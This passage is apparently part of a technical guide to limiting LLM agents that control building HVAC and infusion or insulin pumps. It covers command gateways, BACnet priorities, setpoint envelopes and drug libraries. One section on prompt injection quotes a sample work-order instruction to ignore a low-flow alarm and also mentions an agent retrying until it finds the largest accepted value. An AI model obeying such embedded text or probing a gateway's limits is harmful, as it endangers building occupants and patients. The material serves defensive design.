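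### Clipping, refusing or asking again

When a command fails a check, the gateway can clip it to the nearest limit, refuse it, or ask the model for another. Clipping keeps the equipment running, but it can hide what happened. The learning controller in *A Unified Python Framework for Direct PPO-based Control of AHUs* (2026) outputs a number *a* from −1 to 1 for an air handler's flow, which the program clips to

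*u* = min(1, max(0, *a*)).

Every output from −1 to 0 therefore sets the requested flow to zero, so the controller could change its output from −0.9 to −0.1 without affecting the room.

Silent clipping can mislead a language-model agent more seriously, because the prompt often includes a history of the agent's own actions. Suppose the supply air is at 16 °C and the agent requests 10 °C. The gateway clips this to 12 °C without telling the agent, and the room cools by 0.4 °C over the next half hour. The true effect is 0.1 °C in the room for each degree of supply-air cooling. But the agent's history records a reduction of 6 degrees instead of 4, so the agent infers an effect of only 0.067 °C per degree. The next time it wants to cool the room by 0.3 °C, it will lower the supply air by 4.5 degrees when 3 would be enough. The gateway will pass that request if it falls within the permitted range.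 The agent might also conclude that the cooling coil is failing and call out a technician. An easy fix is to return the requested value, the applied value and the reason for the difference, and to put the applied value in the history.

Refusing a command is simpler to reason about, provided the gateway has a sensible fallback, such as keeping the old setpoint or handing that step to a conventional controller.

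Asking the agent again after a rejected command can fix an error such as a missing bracket. But retrying takes time, during which the state may change, and an agent with unlimited attempts can keep trying until it finds the largest value that the gateway accepts. Demirel and colleagues allow one retry and then use PPO for that step.

The check should remain ordinary code. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) uses a language-model "validator" that is prompted to check with a validation tool whether heater outputs lie between 0 and 30, then answer true or false. If it answers false, another agent is notified of the violation and takes over. The tool already returns the right answer, so passing it through a language model only adds a chance of error.

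A reasonable default is to refuse a command outside the limits, and to clip it to the nearest limit only when that limit is safer than the requested value and the agent will be told of the change. Cutting an insulin dose from 3 units to a maximum of 1.5 can meet both conditions, but raising a dose to reach a minimum would not.

### BACnet's sixteen priorities

A command that passes the gateway may still conflict with one from a schedule or an operator. BACnet, a standard maintained by the engineering society ASHRAE, settles such conflicts with a priority array. Each commandable property has its own array of 16 slots, with slot 1 the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest (ASHRAE, 2025). Each slot holds either a value or Null, meaning no command at that level. The equipment uses the value in the lowest-numbered slot that isn't Null. If all 16 are Null, it uses a preset value called the relinquish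 default.

The standard fixes the mechanism, and Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* lists the usual meanings of the levels:

| Level | Usual use | Should an agent write here? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety | No |
| 2 | Automatic life safety | No |
| 5 | Critical equipment control, such as defrosting | No |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times | No |
| 8 | Manual commands from an operator | No |
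| 3, 4, 7 | Available | No, because they outrank the operator |
| 9 to 15 | Available | Yes, at one level reserved for the agent |
| 16 | Available, and the default when a command gives no priority | Preferably not |

Any program that omits a priority writes at level 16, the lowest priority. If the agent also wrote there, it and that program would overwrite each other's values, and when one released its command it would clear the other's.

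The right level between 9 and 15 depends on the site. Siemens' *Lighting Control* assigns levels 9 to 12 to automatic modes but lets the scheduler write at level 8, the same level as the operator. While the schedule was active, an agent at level 12 would have no effect. The agent needs a priority just above that of the program it is meant to adjust. If that would put the agent above the operator, the engineer should move the program to a lower priority instead.

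#### Releasing an abandoned command

Suppose the schedule has written 16 °C at level 16 and the agent has written 13 °C at level 14. The air handler uses 13. If an operator then writes 15 at level 8, the air handler uses 15. When the operator releases level 8, the setpoint returns to the agent's 13, even if the agent crashed the day before, because BACnet commands do not expire when their sender goes offline. Schneider Electric's *How to Relinquish a BACnet point/value at a given priority* (2018) addresses the common complaint that a schedule cannot change a point because something else still holds it at a higher priority.

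A program releases a command by writing Null at the command's priority level, so writing Null at level 16 does not release a value written at level 14. The gateway should therefore keep a time limit for each value it has written and write the Null itself when the time runs out, without waiting for the agent. A gateway that has crashed cannot do this, so critical equipment also needs its own timer. Engineers should set the relinquish default to a value that is safe for an unattended building.

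Some writable properties are not commandable and have no priority array, so the most recent write takes effect, as Chipkin explains. Physical outputs always have the array, but the manufacturer decides whether to include one for the software values that often hold setpoints. If the gateway tries to release a setpoint that has no array by writing Null, BACnet requires the device to ignore the Null and report success, according to ASHRAE. The gateway would log a successful release while the agent's 13 °C stayed in force. Reading the point back would show that the value had not changed, and the gateway would then have to write the earlier value explicitly.

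#### Priority does not identify the sender

The sender sets the priority number in its own message, so a misconfigured agent could write at level 1, and the array would rank its command above the fire system's at level 2. A separate mechanism has to verify who the sender is and whether it may use that level.

BACnet Secure Connect, the encrypted version of the protocol, admits only devices with a trusted digital certificate. According to ASHRAE (2024), this keeps outsiders off the network but gives every device inside equal authority. ASHRAE's addendum lets the receiving device check the sender's identity against a policy. Separate permissions cover adjusting setpoints ("adjust"), writing values at run time ("control") and commanding at priorities that would limit normal control ("override"). An agent that supervises setpoints might need only "adjust". The policy can also have a start and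 an end time. An access token carrying the policy works only for the device named in the token, so another device can't use a stolen token under its own identity.

The 2024 edition of the standard includes these features (ASHRAE SSPC 135, *ANSI/ASHRAE 135-2024 Now Published*, 2024), but buildings keep their controllers for decades, and many of those controllers cannot apply such policies. In these buildings, the gateway and the network have to restrict the agent's commands. Even new equipment identifies a device by number but does not identify the program running on it. If the agent shares a device identity with the operator's workstation, its commands look like the operator's, so the gateway should have its own identity. Standards for identifying the agents themselves are at an early stage. The International Telecommunication Union formed a group on the subject in July 2026, according to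 *What ITU’s New Trust Framework for Agentic AI Means for Building Automation*.

Authentication still leaves the value unchecked. A properly identified agent with permission to adjust setpoints can ask for 55 °C.

### Valid syntax and safe values

A schema is a formal description of the replies that a program will accept, for example an object with a point name from a given list and a number. With schema-constrained output, the model's reply must match the schema. The program can check the finished reply or enforce the schema while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from a probability distribution. To enforce the schema during writing, the program sets the probability of every token that would break it to zero and scales up the rest, so the model cannot produce a malformed reply unless the reply is cut off before it is complete.

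In 2025, researchers tested a schema that allowed only two replies, 0 and 1, on a simulated oven with a thermostat. A prompt in plain English told a language model to switch the heater on below 140 °C, switch it off above 160 °C and otherwise keep the last action. A program checked each reply. If a reply was invalid, the program asked again a few times, then fell back on the same rule written as code. In the main run, the model's replies matched the coded rule at every step, and both switched the heater 20 times. The model never gave an invalid reply, so the run did not test the fallback. The experiment shows that a model can follow a simple thermostat rule, but it doesn't show that an oven needs a model, since the code implements the same rule.

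The same experiment shows the limits of a schema. When the researchers removed the instruction to keep the last action, the heater switched 58 times instead of 20, which would wear out a real switch much sooner. Any string of 0s and 1s is valid under the schema, however fast it alternates. A "1" is also valid when the oven is at 175 °C, and rejecting it requires a check that uses the temperature.

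The Karlsruhe results suggest a similar problem. At one setting, Llama-3.1-8B produced no invalid JSON, the structured format that Demirel and colleagues required, yet the system fell back on PPO in 8.47% of steps. Most likely, the replies had the right format but broke another rule, such as the requirement that the weights add up to 1.

A fixed minimum and maximum are worth including in the schema, but a limit that changes with glucose or occupancy belongs in the gateway. A strict schema can also do harm if every valid reply is an action. A model that receives a garbled sensor reading may then have no way to report it, and will output a number because the schema requires one. The schema should always include "no change" and "ask a person" as valid replies.

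### Manuals, work orders and messages as untrusted input

Agents are useful in buildings partly because they can read documents that ordinary controllers cannot. But these documents go into the same prompt as the agent's instructions, so the model may obey a sentence that was only meant to inform it. Prompt injection is the use of such text to change what a model does, as in the Gemini smart-home attack. The text can look routine. A work order might say "ignore the low-flow alarm on the fourth floor and keep the exhaust at 20%", an instruction that applied only during one afternoon's repair and would be wrong to follow a month later.

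Joo and Kim found that their agents used lessons from the plant's operating journal when the lessons were in the prompt, but seldom when the agents had to search for them. A false lesson in the prompt would presumably influence the agents as much as a true one.

Some defences clean up the input. *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems* (2026) describes a building assistant that removes code markers, headings and speaker labels from earlier conversation before showing it to the model again. Its prompts also include a rule that nothing in the transcript can change the rules or the output format. These measures make the model less likely to treat old text as a new instruction. But the work order above contains no markup to remove, and the added rule is only text in a prompt.

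CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, lists prompt injection among the risks of using AI with industrial equipment and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the system doesn't need standing access to the network. An agent that issues commands still needs a path into the network, which is a reason to make the gateway the only path.

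Limits outside the model hold even when text misleads it. In the notation introduced earlier, text can change the proposed action *a*, but the equipment receives *u = F(a, s)*, and the designer has built *F* so that *u* lies in *A(s)* for every possible *a*. No text the model reads can therefore move *u* outside *A(s)*, so the designer doesn't have to foresee what an attacker might write.

The argument fails if the text can affect anything besides *a*. That happens if the agent can edit the gateway's settings, if the gateway takes the state *s* from the agent's summary, or if a model fills in the limits from an equipment manual. An engineer should enter the limits, and changing them should require a credential the agent does not have.

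An attacker who controls the text can still choose any action that the gateway permits. If the agent sends typed setpoints, the attacker might set every room at once to the most wasteful or least comfortable permitted temperature. An attacker limited to four controllers can pick the worst one or switch between them in the worst way, and engineers can test for both before they connect the agent.

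## Setting limits for heating, cooling and ventilation

A misled agent can still send any value the gateway permits, so the building must tolerate every permitted value. Engineers can specify the permitted values, rates of change and combinations of setpoints in a setpoint envelope, which is the building's version of the permitted set *A(s)*. Most of the numbers they need are already in manufacturers' data sheets, building codes and the standards for conventional controls.

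### Combining limits from several sources

Each source may give a lowest value, a highest value or both. The envelope runs from the highest of the lower limits to the lowest of the upper limits. In this invented example, an air handler supplies an occupied office that needs cooling:

| Reason for the limit | Lowest supply air | Highest supply air |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment: the coil and its controls work reliably | 10 °C | 35 °C |
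| Comfort: colder air causes draughts at the desks | 13 °C | none |
| Capacity: the fans cannot deliver enough warmer air | none | 18 °C |
| Envelope | 13 °C | 18 °C |

The engineer should record the reason for each limit beside its value, because the reason determines when the limit can lapse. A limit that prevents draughts can lapse at night when the office is empty, but one that protects the coil must apply at all hours.

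### Law, code and advice

Three ASHRAE documents supply many of the numbers for these limits. Guideline 36 contains advisory control sequences, which are step-by-step rules for running common HVAC equipment. An addendum to the current 2024 edition describes a guideline as "not definitive" and conformance as voluntary (ASHRAE, 2026).

California has written parts of Guideline 36 into its energy code. Since 1 January 2026, the code's prescriptive route has required controller logic from a certified library based on the guideline, according to the California Energy Commission's *Blueprint Newsletter* (2025). A project with an uncertified library can still comply through the performance route, in which the designer shows that the whole building stays within an energy budget.

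Standard 55 covers thermal comfort. The 2023 edition is current, and ASHRAE (2026) released a proposed addendum to it for public review in June. Compliance is voluntary until a jurisdiction makes it mandatory, as ASHRAE (2012) explained in an addendum to an earlier edition.

Standard 170, which covers ventilation in health-care facilities, is the standard most likely to bind a hospital, because authorities adopt and enforce it. The newest edition dates from 2025, but authorities enforce different editions, so the American Society for Health Care Engineering (ASHE, 2025) advises hospitals to ask their local authority which one to follow.

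ASHRAE wrote none of the three for language-model agents, and no newer standard appears to set HVAC limits for them. *AI-Optimized Building Controls*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a project that compares AI controllers with Guideline 36 as a baseline. The researchers have also written scripts that test whether a control sequence conforms to the guideline. These can check the conventional program underneath an agent, but they don't show that the agent's own choices are safe.

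ASHRAE prohibits entering content from its publications into any AI tool, so an operator may not paste an ASHRAE standard into the agent's prompt and let the model work out the limits. An engineer has to read the standard and enter the numbers in the gateway.

### Limits that depend on weather and operating mode

Guideline 36 is a starting point for the supply-air temperature range. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's software version of the guideline's May 2020 text, *Buildings.Controls.OBC.ASHRAE.G36.AHUs.MultiZone.VAV.SetPoints*, uses 12 to 18 °C for cooling in mild, dry climates. In humid climates, the top of the range is typically 16 °C or lower.

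The reason is that air usually leaves a working cooling coil nearly saturated, so warmer supply air carries more moisture into the room. Saturated air at 18 °C holds enough water vapour to bring a 24 °C room to about 69% relative humidity, compared with about 50% for saturated air at 13 °C, before the people in the room add any more.

The highest setpoint also falls as the weather warms. When it is 16 °C or colder outdoors, the supply air can be as warm as 18 °C. At 21 °C or above, the setpoint is 12 °C. In between, the highest possible setpoint follows a straight line:

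*T*max = 18 − 6 × (*T*outdoor − 16) / 5

The software uses this line to calculate a setpoint, which is 14.4 °C when it is 19 °C outdoors. If a designer used the same line as the agent's upper limit, the agent could choose only 12 °C whenever it was warmer than 21 °C outdoors. A higher limit would give the agent a range of setpoints to choose from in summer.

The limits should also depend on the operating mode. During morning warm-up, the same software sets the supply air to 35 °C, which would be far too hot for an occupied room that needs cooling. A single range wide enough for both modes, from 12 to 35 °C, would catch few mistakes. The gateway should keep a separate range for each mode and read the mode from the building automation system.

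ASHRAE (2024) added three optional humidity limits to Guideline 36, based on the dew point, the temperature at which moisture begins to condense out of air. The designer can measure the dew point outdoors, in the air returning from the rooms, in the rooms, or in any combination of these. But in several warm, humid climate zones, ASHRAE's energy standard prohibits dehumidification controls from impeding supply-air temperature adjustments. An engineer in Miami should therefore check the energy code before capping the supply-air temperature to keep rooms dry.

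Outdoor air quality can change the limits too. Many air handlers have an economizer, which cools the building with outdoor air when the weather allows. Standards Norway's *ASHRAE Guideline 36-2024* lists a new pollution mode that disables the economizer when outdoor contaminants exceed a threshold. An agent should not be able to switch the economizer back on to save energy while this mode is active.

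### Comfort and occupancy

Under Standard 55, the comfortable temperature range varies by room because comfort also depends on radiant heat, humidity, air speed, and people's clothing and activity. According to the summary from ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, users should apply all the criteria together because these factors interact. In practice, an engineer assumes typical clothing and activity, calculates a comfortable range for the room and enters it in the gateway.

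That range needs a margin because the gateway usually receives only a thermostat reading. ASHRAE warns in training slides that thermostats are not proxies for thermal comfort. Someone beside a sunny window may be too hot while the sensor on the far wall reads 24 °C. The standard also assumes that occupants are healthy adults, so a care home for frail people needs limits based on medical advice.

ASHRAE also limits how far the temperature may drift during a given period. The 2012 addendum has these values:

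| Period | 15 min | 30 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 1.1 °C | 1.7 °C | 2.2 °C | 2.8 °C | 3.3 °C |

All five limits apply at once. They cover operative temperature, which combines the temperatures of the air and surrounding surfaces, and they exempt changes that occupants make themselves. An agent allowed to move a room's setpoint by 0.5 °C every five minutes could move it by 1.5 °C in 15 minutes. If the room's temperature changed as much, it would exceed the first limit. The gateway should compare each new room setpoint with the setpoints over all five periods.

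Comfort limits can widen when a room is empty, provided the building has time to recover before people return. The gateway should treat a room as occupied if the occupancy sensor stops reporting. Guideline 36 has a similar rule for fans. If a zone's airflow request is unknown, the controller uses the maximum.

### Isolation rooms and other hospital spaces

Health limits are less flexible. The 2021 edition of Standard 170 has specifications for more than 80 room types, according to an ASHRAE fact sheet. It requires an airborne infection isolation room to have at least 12 air changes per hour, at least two of them with outdoor air, and a pressure at least 2.5 pascals below that of adjoining spaces. One air change is a volume of air equal to the room's volume, so a 40 m³ isolation room needs an exhaust flow of at least 480 m³ per hour, or 0.133 m³/s.

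The air-change rate also determines how long the room takes to clear after an infectious patient leaves. If the air mixes perfectly and nothing adds more particles, the fraction *r* that remains after *t* hours at *n* air changes per hour is

*r* = e^(−*nt*), so *t* = ln(1/*r*) / *n*.

At 12 air changes per hour, removing 99% of airborne particles takes 23 minutes and removing 99.9% takes 35. If an agent halved the airflow as soon as the patient left, both times would double. These times assume that air mixes perfectly, which it doesn't in real rooms, so the hospital should set a longer clearing time, and the agent should not be able to shorten it.

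Some hospital rooms may run with less airflow when they are empty. The 2021 edition of ASHRAE's health care ventilation standard added a column for this to its ventilation tables, as Fabris reports in *ASHRAE updates health care facility ventilation standard*, and the 2025 edition clarifies the rules for outpatient spaces. Lower airflow does not relax the pressure requirement. A draft ASHRAE addendum would require the correct pressure relationships in every HVAC mode.

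An agent should also have no command that switches a room between positive and negative pressure. The trade publication ACHR News reports that the 2017 edition clarified a ban on controls that change the pressure relationship between spaces. The ban covers all spaces, including ordinary ones.

### Limiting how fast a setpoint moves

A rate limit restricts how far each decision can move a setpoint. Suppose the supply air may range from 13 to 18 °C and may move by at most 0.5 °C per five-minute decision. If the last setpoint was *u*₀ and the agent requests *a*, the gateway first works out the lowest and highest values it can apply now:

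*L* = max(13, *u*₀ − 0.5) and *H* = min(18, *u*₀ + 0.5).

It then applies *u* = min(*H*, max(*L*, *a*)).

Suppose the setpoint is 14 °C, the agent requests 21 °C, and the gateway clips the request instead of refusing it. The first decision raises the setpoint to 14.5 °C. If the agent keeps requesting 21 °C, the setpoint reaches the 18 °C cap after eight decisions, or 40 minutes at five minutes per decision.

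An operator therefore has 40 minutes to notice the rise. The gateway should require a new request for each step. If it stored 21 °C as a target and kept moving towards it, one mistaken request could continue to take effect long after the agent had crashed. However, a rate limit only delays a bad setpoint, and it doesn't prevent an agent from holding the supply air at 18 °C for a week.

The rate can differ between directions. Guideline 36 uses a rule called trim and respond, which ASHRAE (2019) revised in an addendum. Rooms that are too warm send requests for colder air. The controller raises the supply-air setpoint in small steps to save energy while there are few requests, and lowers it in larger steps when there are more. With the laboratory's default values, it acts every two minutes, raising the setpoint by 0.1 °C if there are no more than two requests. Otherwise it lowers the setpoint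 by 0.2 °C for each request above two, up to 0.6 °C per step. Going from 12 to 18 °C therefore takes at least two hours, while going back can take 20 minutes.

Fans need their own rate limits, which should be set in the local controller. Documentation from OpenModelica, an open-source modelling project, gives a limit of 10% per minute on changes in fan speed for one type of air handler. A fan would therefore take seven minutes to go from 30% to full speed, even if the agent requested full speed immediately.

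### Minimum on and off times

Frequent starts wear out compressors, so the local controller should enforce a minimum running time after each start and a minimum rest after each stop. If a compressor must run for at least 10 minutes and then rest for at least 5, it can start at most four times an hour, however often the agent changes its request. The actual times should come from the manufacturer. The controller should apply these limits at a higher BACnet priority than the agent's commands, but a safety shutdown must be able to end a run early.

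A delay can also be too long. Some air handlers have several fans that start in stages, and Guideline 36 used to require a 15-minute wait before each additional stage. With six stages, the last would start 75 minutes after the first, which could leave a large system short of air. ASHRAE cut the wait to 5 minutes in February 2026, after the shorter delay proved stable in tests in several buildings, so the last of six stages can now start after 25 minutes.

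The same addendum lets another fan start if the duct pressure stays more than 10% below its setpoint for five minutes. The original rule was based only on total airflow, which can look adequate while a room at the end of a long duct gets too little air. A designer could limit an agent in the same way, with a normal delay that ends early if a measured condition is met.

### Why separate ranges are not enough

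Two setpoints can each be in range and still fail together. Consider a room at 24 °C in which people, computers and sunlight add 6 kW of heat. The air handler may supply air at 13 to 18 °C, and the airflow may range from 0.3 to 0.8 m³/s. The cooling in kilowatts is

*Q* = 1.2 × *V* × (*T*room − *T*supply),

where *V* is the airflow in cubic metres per second. The factor 1.2 is the heat, in kilojoules, that warms one cubic metre of air by one degree. (The formula leaves out the energy needed to remove moisture.)

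Suppose the agent chooses air at 18 °C and an airflow of 0.5 m³/s. Both values are in range, but they provide only 1.2 × 0.5 × 6 = 3.6 kW of cooling, which is not enough. At the same airflow, air at 13 °C provides 1.2 × 0.5 × 11 = 6.6 kW, which is enough.

With the 18 °C air, the room warms to 28 °C, where the cooling matches the load. If the air, furniture and surfaces together absorb 2,000 kJ per degree, the room warms by about 0.9 °C in 15 minutes, 1.7 °C in half an hour and 2.6 °C in an hour. It stays just within ASHRAE's limits on temperature drift for the first half hour but exceeds the one-hour limit.

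#### The joint constraint

To hold the room at 24 °C or below, the cooling must at least equal the heat load *P*:

1.2 × *V* × (*T*room − *T*supply) ≥ *P*.

Dividing by 1.2 × *V* and rearranging gives an upper limit on the supply temperature that depends on the airflow:

*T*supply ≤ *T*room − *P* / (1.2 × *V*).

For this room the limit is 24 − 5/*V*. At 0.5 m³/s the supply air can be no warmer than 14 °C. The same inequality gives the least airflow for each supply temperature, rounded up here:

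| Supply air | 13 °C | 14 °C | 16 °C | 18 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least airflow | 0.46 m³/s | 0.50 m³/s | 0.63 m³/s | 0.84 m³/s |

The last combination is impossible because the airflow can't exceed 0.8 m³/s. While the load is 6 kW, 18 °C is unacceptable at every permitted airflow.

A joint constraint on supply temperature and airflow excludes the bad combinations and gives the agent more freedom than tightened separate ranges. An engineer could instead keep the ranges separate and tighten them until every combination works, for example by requiring supply air no warmer than 14 °C and airflow of at least 0.5 m³/s. These limits would rule out 16 °C at 0.7 m³/s, which provides 6.7 kW and is adequate.

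The room can also get too cold. Air at 13 °C and 0.8 m³/s removes 10.6 kW, which would eventually cool the room to about 19 °C. The easiest remedy is to let the room's thermostat control the airflow and let the agent set only the supply temperature. The gateway can then use the room's maximum airflow, 0.8 m³/s, in the constraint, which gives a supply temperature limit of 17.75 °C.

#### Several rooms on one air handler

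An air handler usually serves many rooms, and the supply air has to be cold enough for all of them. The upper limit on its temperature is therefore the lowest value of *T*room − *P* / (1.2 × *V*max) among the rooms. Suppose a smaller room, also at 24 °C, has a load of 2 kW but can receive at most 0.2 m³/s. Its limit is 15.7 °C, so it determines the upper limit for the air handler, although its load is a third of the larger room's.

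The gateway can't measure the heat load directly, but it can estimate it from the airflow and temperatures or use a fixed value high enough for a full room on a hot day. Trim and respond avoids this calculation by using the number of rooms whose thermostats send requests for colder air. By default, it ignores two requests. This keeps one faulty thermostat from controlling the whole system, but it can also leave two rooms too warm, and those should not include a room that stores medicines.

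An isolation room also needs a joint constraint on exhaust and supply flow. If tests show that the exhaust must exceed the supply by 0.03 m³/s to maintain the required pressure, the gateway has to check the difference between the two flows. An exhaust flow of 0.14 m³/s and a supply flow of 0.16 m³/s could each be within range but together push air into the corridor.

#### When limits conflict

Sometimes no value meets every limit. Suppose the supply air is at 18 °C and the airflow is fixed at 0.5 m³/s when a meeting fills the room and raises the load to 6 kW. The joint constraint now requires 14 °C or colder, but the rate limit allows nothing below 17.5 °C, so the permitted set *A(s)* is empty. Keeping the old setpoint would also break the joint constraint.

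The designer has to rank the limits beforehand. A reasonable order is to keep equipment and health limits in force, relax the rate limit in the direction that restores cooling, and alert an operator if that is not enough.

### What narrow limits cost

A cautious rate limit can make a room less comfortable. In the meeting example, again assuming 2,000 kJ per degree, supply air limited to a change of 0.5 °C per five minutes takes 40 minutes to cool from 18 to 14 °C, and the room warms by about 1.1 °C. At 1.5 °C per five minutes, the rate at which the setpoint can fall under Guideline 36, the cooling takes 15 minutes and the room warms by about 0.6 °C.

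Narrow ranges can also waste energy. On a 16 °C day, an economizer can supply outdoor air at about 16 °C without running the chiller. If the upper limit for supply air is 14 °C, the chiller has to cool that air by two degrees, which takes 12 kW of cooling for an air handler moving 5 m³/s. OpenModelica's *Buildings.Obsolete.Controls.OBC.ASHRAE.G36_PR1.AHUs.MultiZone.VAV.SetPoints.SupplyTemperature* explains that the default outdoor range for adjusting the supply air, 16 to 21 °C, was chosen to maximize economizer hours.

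Warmer supply air requires more fan power because the fans must move more of it to provide the same cooling. Providing 6 kW of cooling takes about 1.8 times as much air at 18 °C as at 13 °C. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of airflow in a fixed duct system, so the fans would need about six times the power. The setpoint that uses the least energy therefore changes with the weather and the load. Finding it is a sensible job for an agent, but there is little reason to install one if the limits keep the supply air near 13 °C.

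The gateway's log can help engineers find limits that are too tight. If one rule alters a third of the agent's requests, an engineer should find out whether the agent is choosing badly or the limit is wrong before widening the limit.

### Who may change the limits

Chuan He argues in Facilities Management Advisor's *5 Questions Facilities Managers Should Ask Before Trusting AI with HVAC Optimization* that an AI system should make only limited changes under rules the facility team has approved, and that operators should be able to override it. He founded ClimaMind, an HVAC-optimization company that sells such systems, but his advice is sensible regardless of that commercial interest.

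"The facility team" is too broad for every limit, though. The reason recorded beside each number suggests who should be able to change it:

| Limit | Who may change it |
|---|---|
| Equipment ratings | A controls engineer, using the manufacturer's documents |
| Legal and health minimums | A qualified engineer, with infection-control staff in a hospital, and never below the legal minimum |
| Comfort ranges and energy targets | The facility manager |
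| Temporary exceptions, such as a crowded event | The operator on duty, within the equipment and health limits and with an expiry time |

Some values have no sensible default. The Berkeley software has a starting value of 25 pascals for the minimum duct pressure but none for the maximum, which depends on the design of the building's ducts. An engineer has to supply the maximum for each building and revisit it if the ducts change.

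Changing the control program may also involve the California Energy Commission, which reviews the altered part of the logic when a manufacturer fixes a bug in a certified library. Keeping the agent's limits in the gateway, separate from the certified logic, should make them easier to adjust.

The agent can propose a change to any of these limits and attach supporting data, but only the person responsible for that limit can enter the change.

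## Setting limits for infusion and insulin pumps

An infusion rate that is routine for one drug or patient can kill with another, so a pump's maximum rate is little help in deciding which doses are safe. Hospitals therefore use drug libraries, which set separate limits for each drug and type of patient. Insulin pumps also need limits that account for recent doses, because insulin keeps working for hours. Engineers developed both kinds of limit for human users and conventional software, but an agent's command gateway can apply them too.

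### Drug libraries

A drug library is a table in a hospital pump that lists the permitted concentrations, doses and rates of each drug. It usually has separate entries for different care areas, such as adult and neonatal intensive care. The nurse selects the care area, drug and concentration, enters the patient's weight if the dose depends on it, and programs the rate. The pump then checks the resulting dose against the limits in that entry.

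A dose above a soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override. If the dose is above a hard limit, the nurse has to change it or leave the drug library and use the pump's basic mode, which runs at the programmed rate without checking the drug.

In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) set limits for a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. Their limit for fentanyl, a strong opioid, is 2.2 micrograms (µg) per kilogram per hour. For a 3.5 kg baby, that is 7.7 µg per hour, or 1.54 mL per hour of the unit's 5 µg/mL solution. The unit also has a 10 µg/mL solution. If the syringe holds this solution but the nurse selects the 5 µg/mL one on the pump, the baby gets twice the displayed dose. The pump can't detect the error because its check uses the same wrong concentration.

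Selecting the wrong care area can be far worse. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* (Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues, 2026) describes units that allow up to 500 µg of fentanyl per hour, about 65 times the limit for the baby in Helsinki. The gateway should therefore take the care area, drug and concentration from the hospital's records and a barcode scan, not from the agent.

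#### Testing the limits with deliberate errors

The Helsinki limits are 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which leaves room for rounding. Before the unit adopted them, the researchers programmed test pumps with correct doses and errors for four drugs and two imaginary babies. They based the errors partly on the unit's incident reports, in which the largest overdose was 12-fold.

| What the researchers programmed | Test cases | Alerts |
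|---|---|---|
| The usual dose | 32 | 0 |
| 10 times the usual dose | 32 | 32 |
| 2 or 5 times the usual dose | 64 | 38 |
| A rate meant for another drug | 98 | 24 |

The limits caught every misplaced decimal point but missed many smaller errors, mostly in babies on low doses. Dividing the limit by the intended dose gives the largest multiple of that dose that a baby can receive without an alert. For dopamine, a drug that supports blood pressure, the limit is 16.5 µg per kilogram per minute. A baby who should get 10 can therefore receive 1.65 times the intended dose without an alert, and a baby who should get 2 can receive more than eight times the intended dose. A limit for each patient, set at some multiple of the prescribed dose, would protect both babies equally.

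The limits caught only a quarter of the mix-ups between drugs, because the wrong rate was often plausible. An agent that confuses two pumps could make the same mistake. To catch it, the gateway has to compare each command with the prescription for that patient and pump.

### How often staff override or bypass the limits

The largest recent study covers 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed the pumps' own logs. All seven authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, and the data come from a single pump platform. Staff used the library for 96% of infusions, but they overrode nearly all the warnings they could:

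| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | None |
| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% |
| Large single change in rate | 20.3 | 97.8% |

Many alerts probably came from deliberate changes, such as raising a dose step by step until it worked. The logs don't record the reasons, so a high override rate isn't evidence that nurses were careless. But a nurse who sees an alert on every third infusion, almost always for no useful reason, may dismiss an important one.

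Souza and colleagues also count "good catches", alerts after which someone reprogrammed the pump. There was one for every 34.5 infusions on average, and 68% of them came from hard limits. The count overstates the benefit, because the study treats every hard-limit alert as a good catch. Some nurses may have switched to basic mode and given the dose anyway, and some patients may have needed the blocked dose. The study has no data on how many of the caught doses would have harmed anyone.

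Bypassing was much more common in the adult study, which covers 35,738 infusions in five intensive care units at a hospital in Bogotá. In 2023, the first year of monitoring, staff ran 34% of infusions in basic mode. The pumps blocked 5,589 attempts to exceed a hard limit. One was for 200 mg per hour of the sedative midazolam, when the limit was 15. Of the blocks on high-alert drugs, 76% involved midazolam, fentanyl or noradrenaline. Narváez-Martínez and colleagues describe this figure as the share of potential adverse events prevented, but their data don't support that.

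Persuading staff to use the drug library more may be difficult. The scoping review *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* summarises a 2018 study by Schnock in which the rate of unused libraries was 11.7% before an intervention and 11.4% after it. Wrong-rate errors fell from 5.1% to 2.2%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

#### What this means for an agent

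A soft limit works only if someone stops to think before overriding it, so the agent should not be able to override one. If the gateway sends a warning and the agent can reply "proceed", the limit is no stronger than an instruction in the prompt. Every limit on what the agent can do alone should be hard, and the agent should have no command that puts the pump in basic mode.

A person can still approve a dose above the agent's limit, provided such requests are rare. If an agent made a decision every five minutes and a third of its decisions needed approval, someone would receive 96 requests a day and would probably soon approve them as automatically as the nurses dismissed their alerts. When requests become common, the hospital should find out whether the limit is too tight or the agent is dosing badly.

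### What the pump standard and the FDA's guidance require

The international standard for infusion pumps is IEC 60601-2-24. The second edition, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2012), is still current. A third edition is in development, according to a page from Albania's standards body (DPS, *IEC 60601-2-24 ED3*).

The standard mainly concerns whether the pump delivers what the user programmed. According to engineer Liem Lam's comparison of the two editions, a pump must protect against delivering too much even when one of its parts has failed. If it delivers too much, it must sound a high-priority alarm and either stop or slow to a rate just high enough to keep the line open. It must also protect the patient from getting too little when the tubing is blocked. The second edition added a requirement that manufacturers address every cause of under-delivery in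 their risk management.

A pump can meet all these requirements and still deliver a fatal dose if someone programs it to. In the fluorouracil case, the pump accurately delivered the programmed rate, but that rate was wrong. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 60601-2-24*, the draft third edition would also apply an IEC standard for closed-loop controllers, which measure a patient's condition and adjust treatment automatically. Such a controller's task is closer to an agent's, but the draft could still change.

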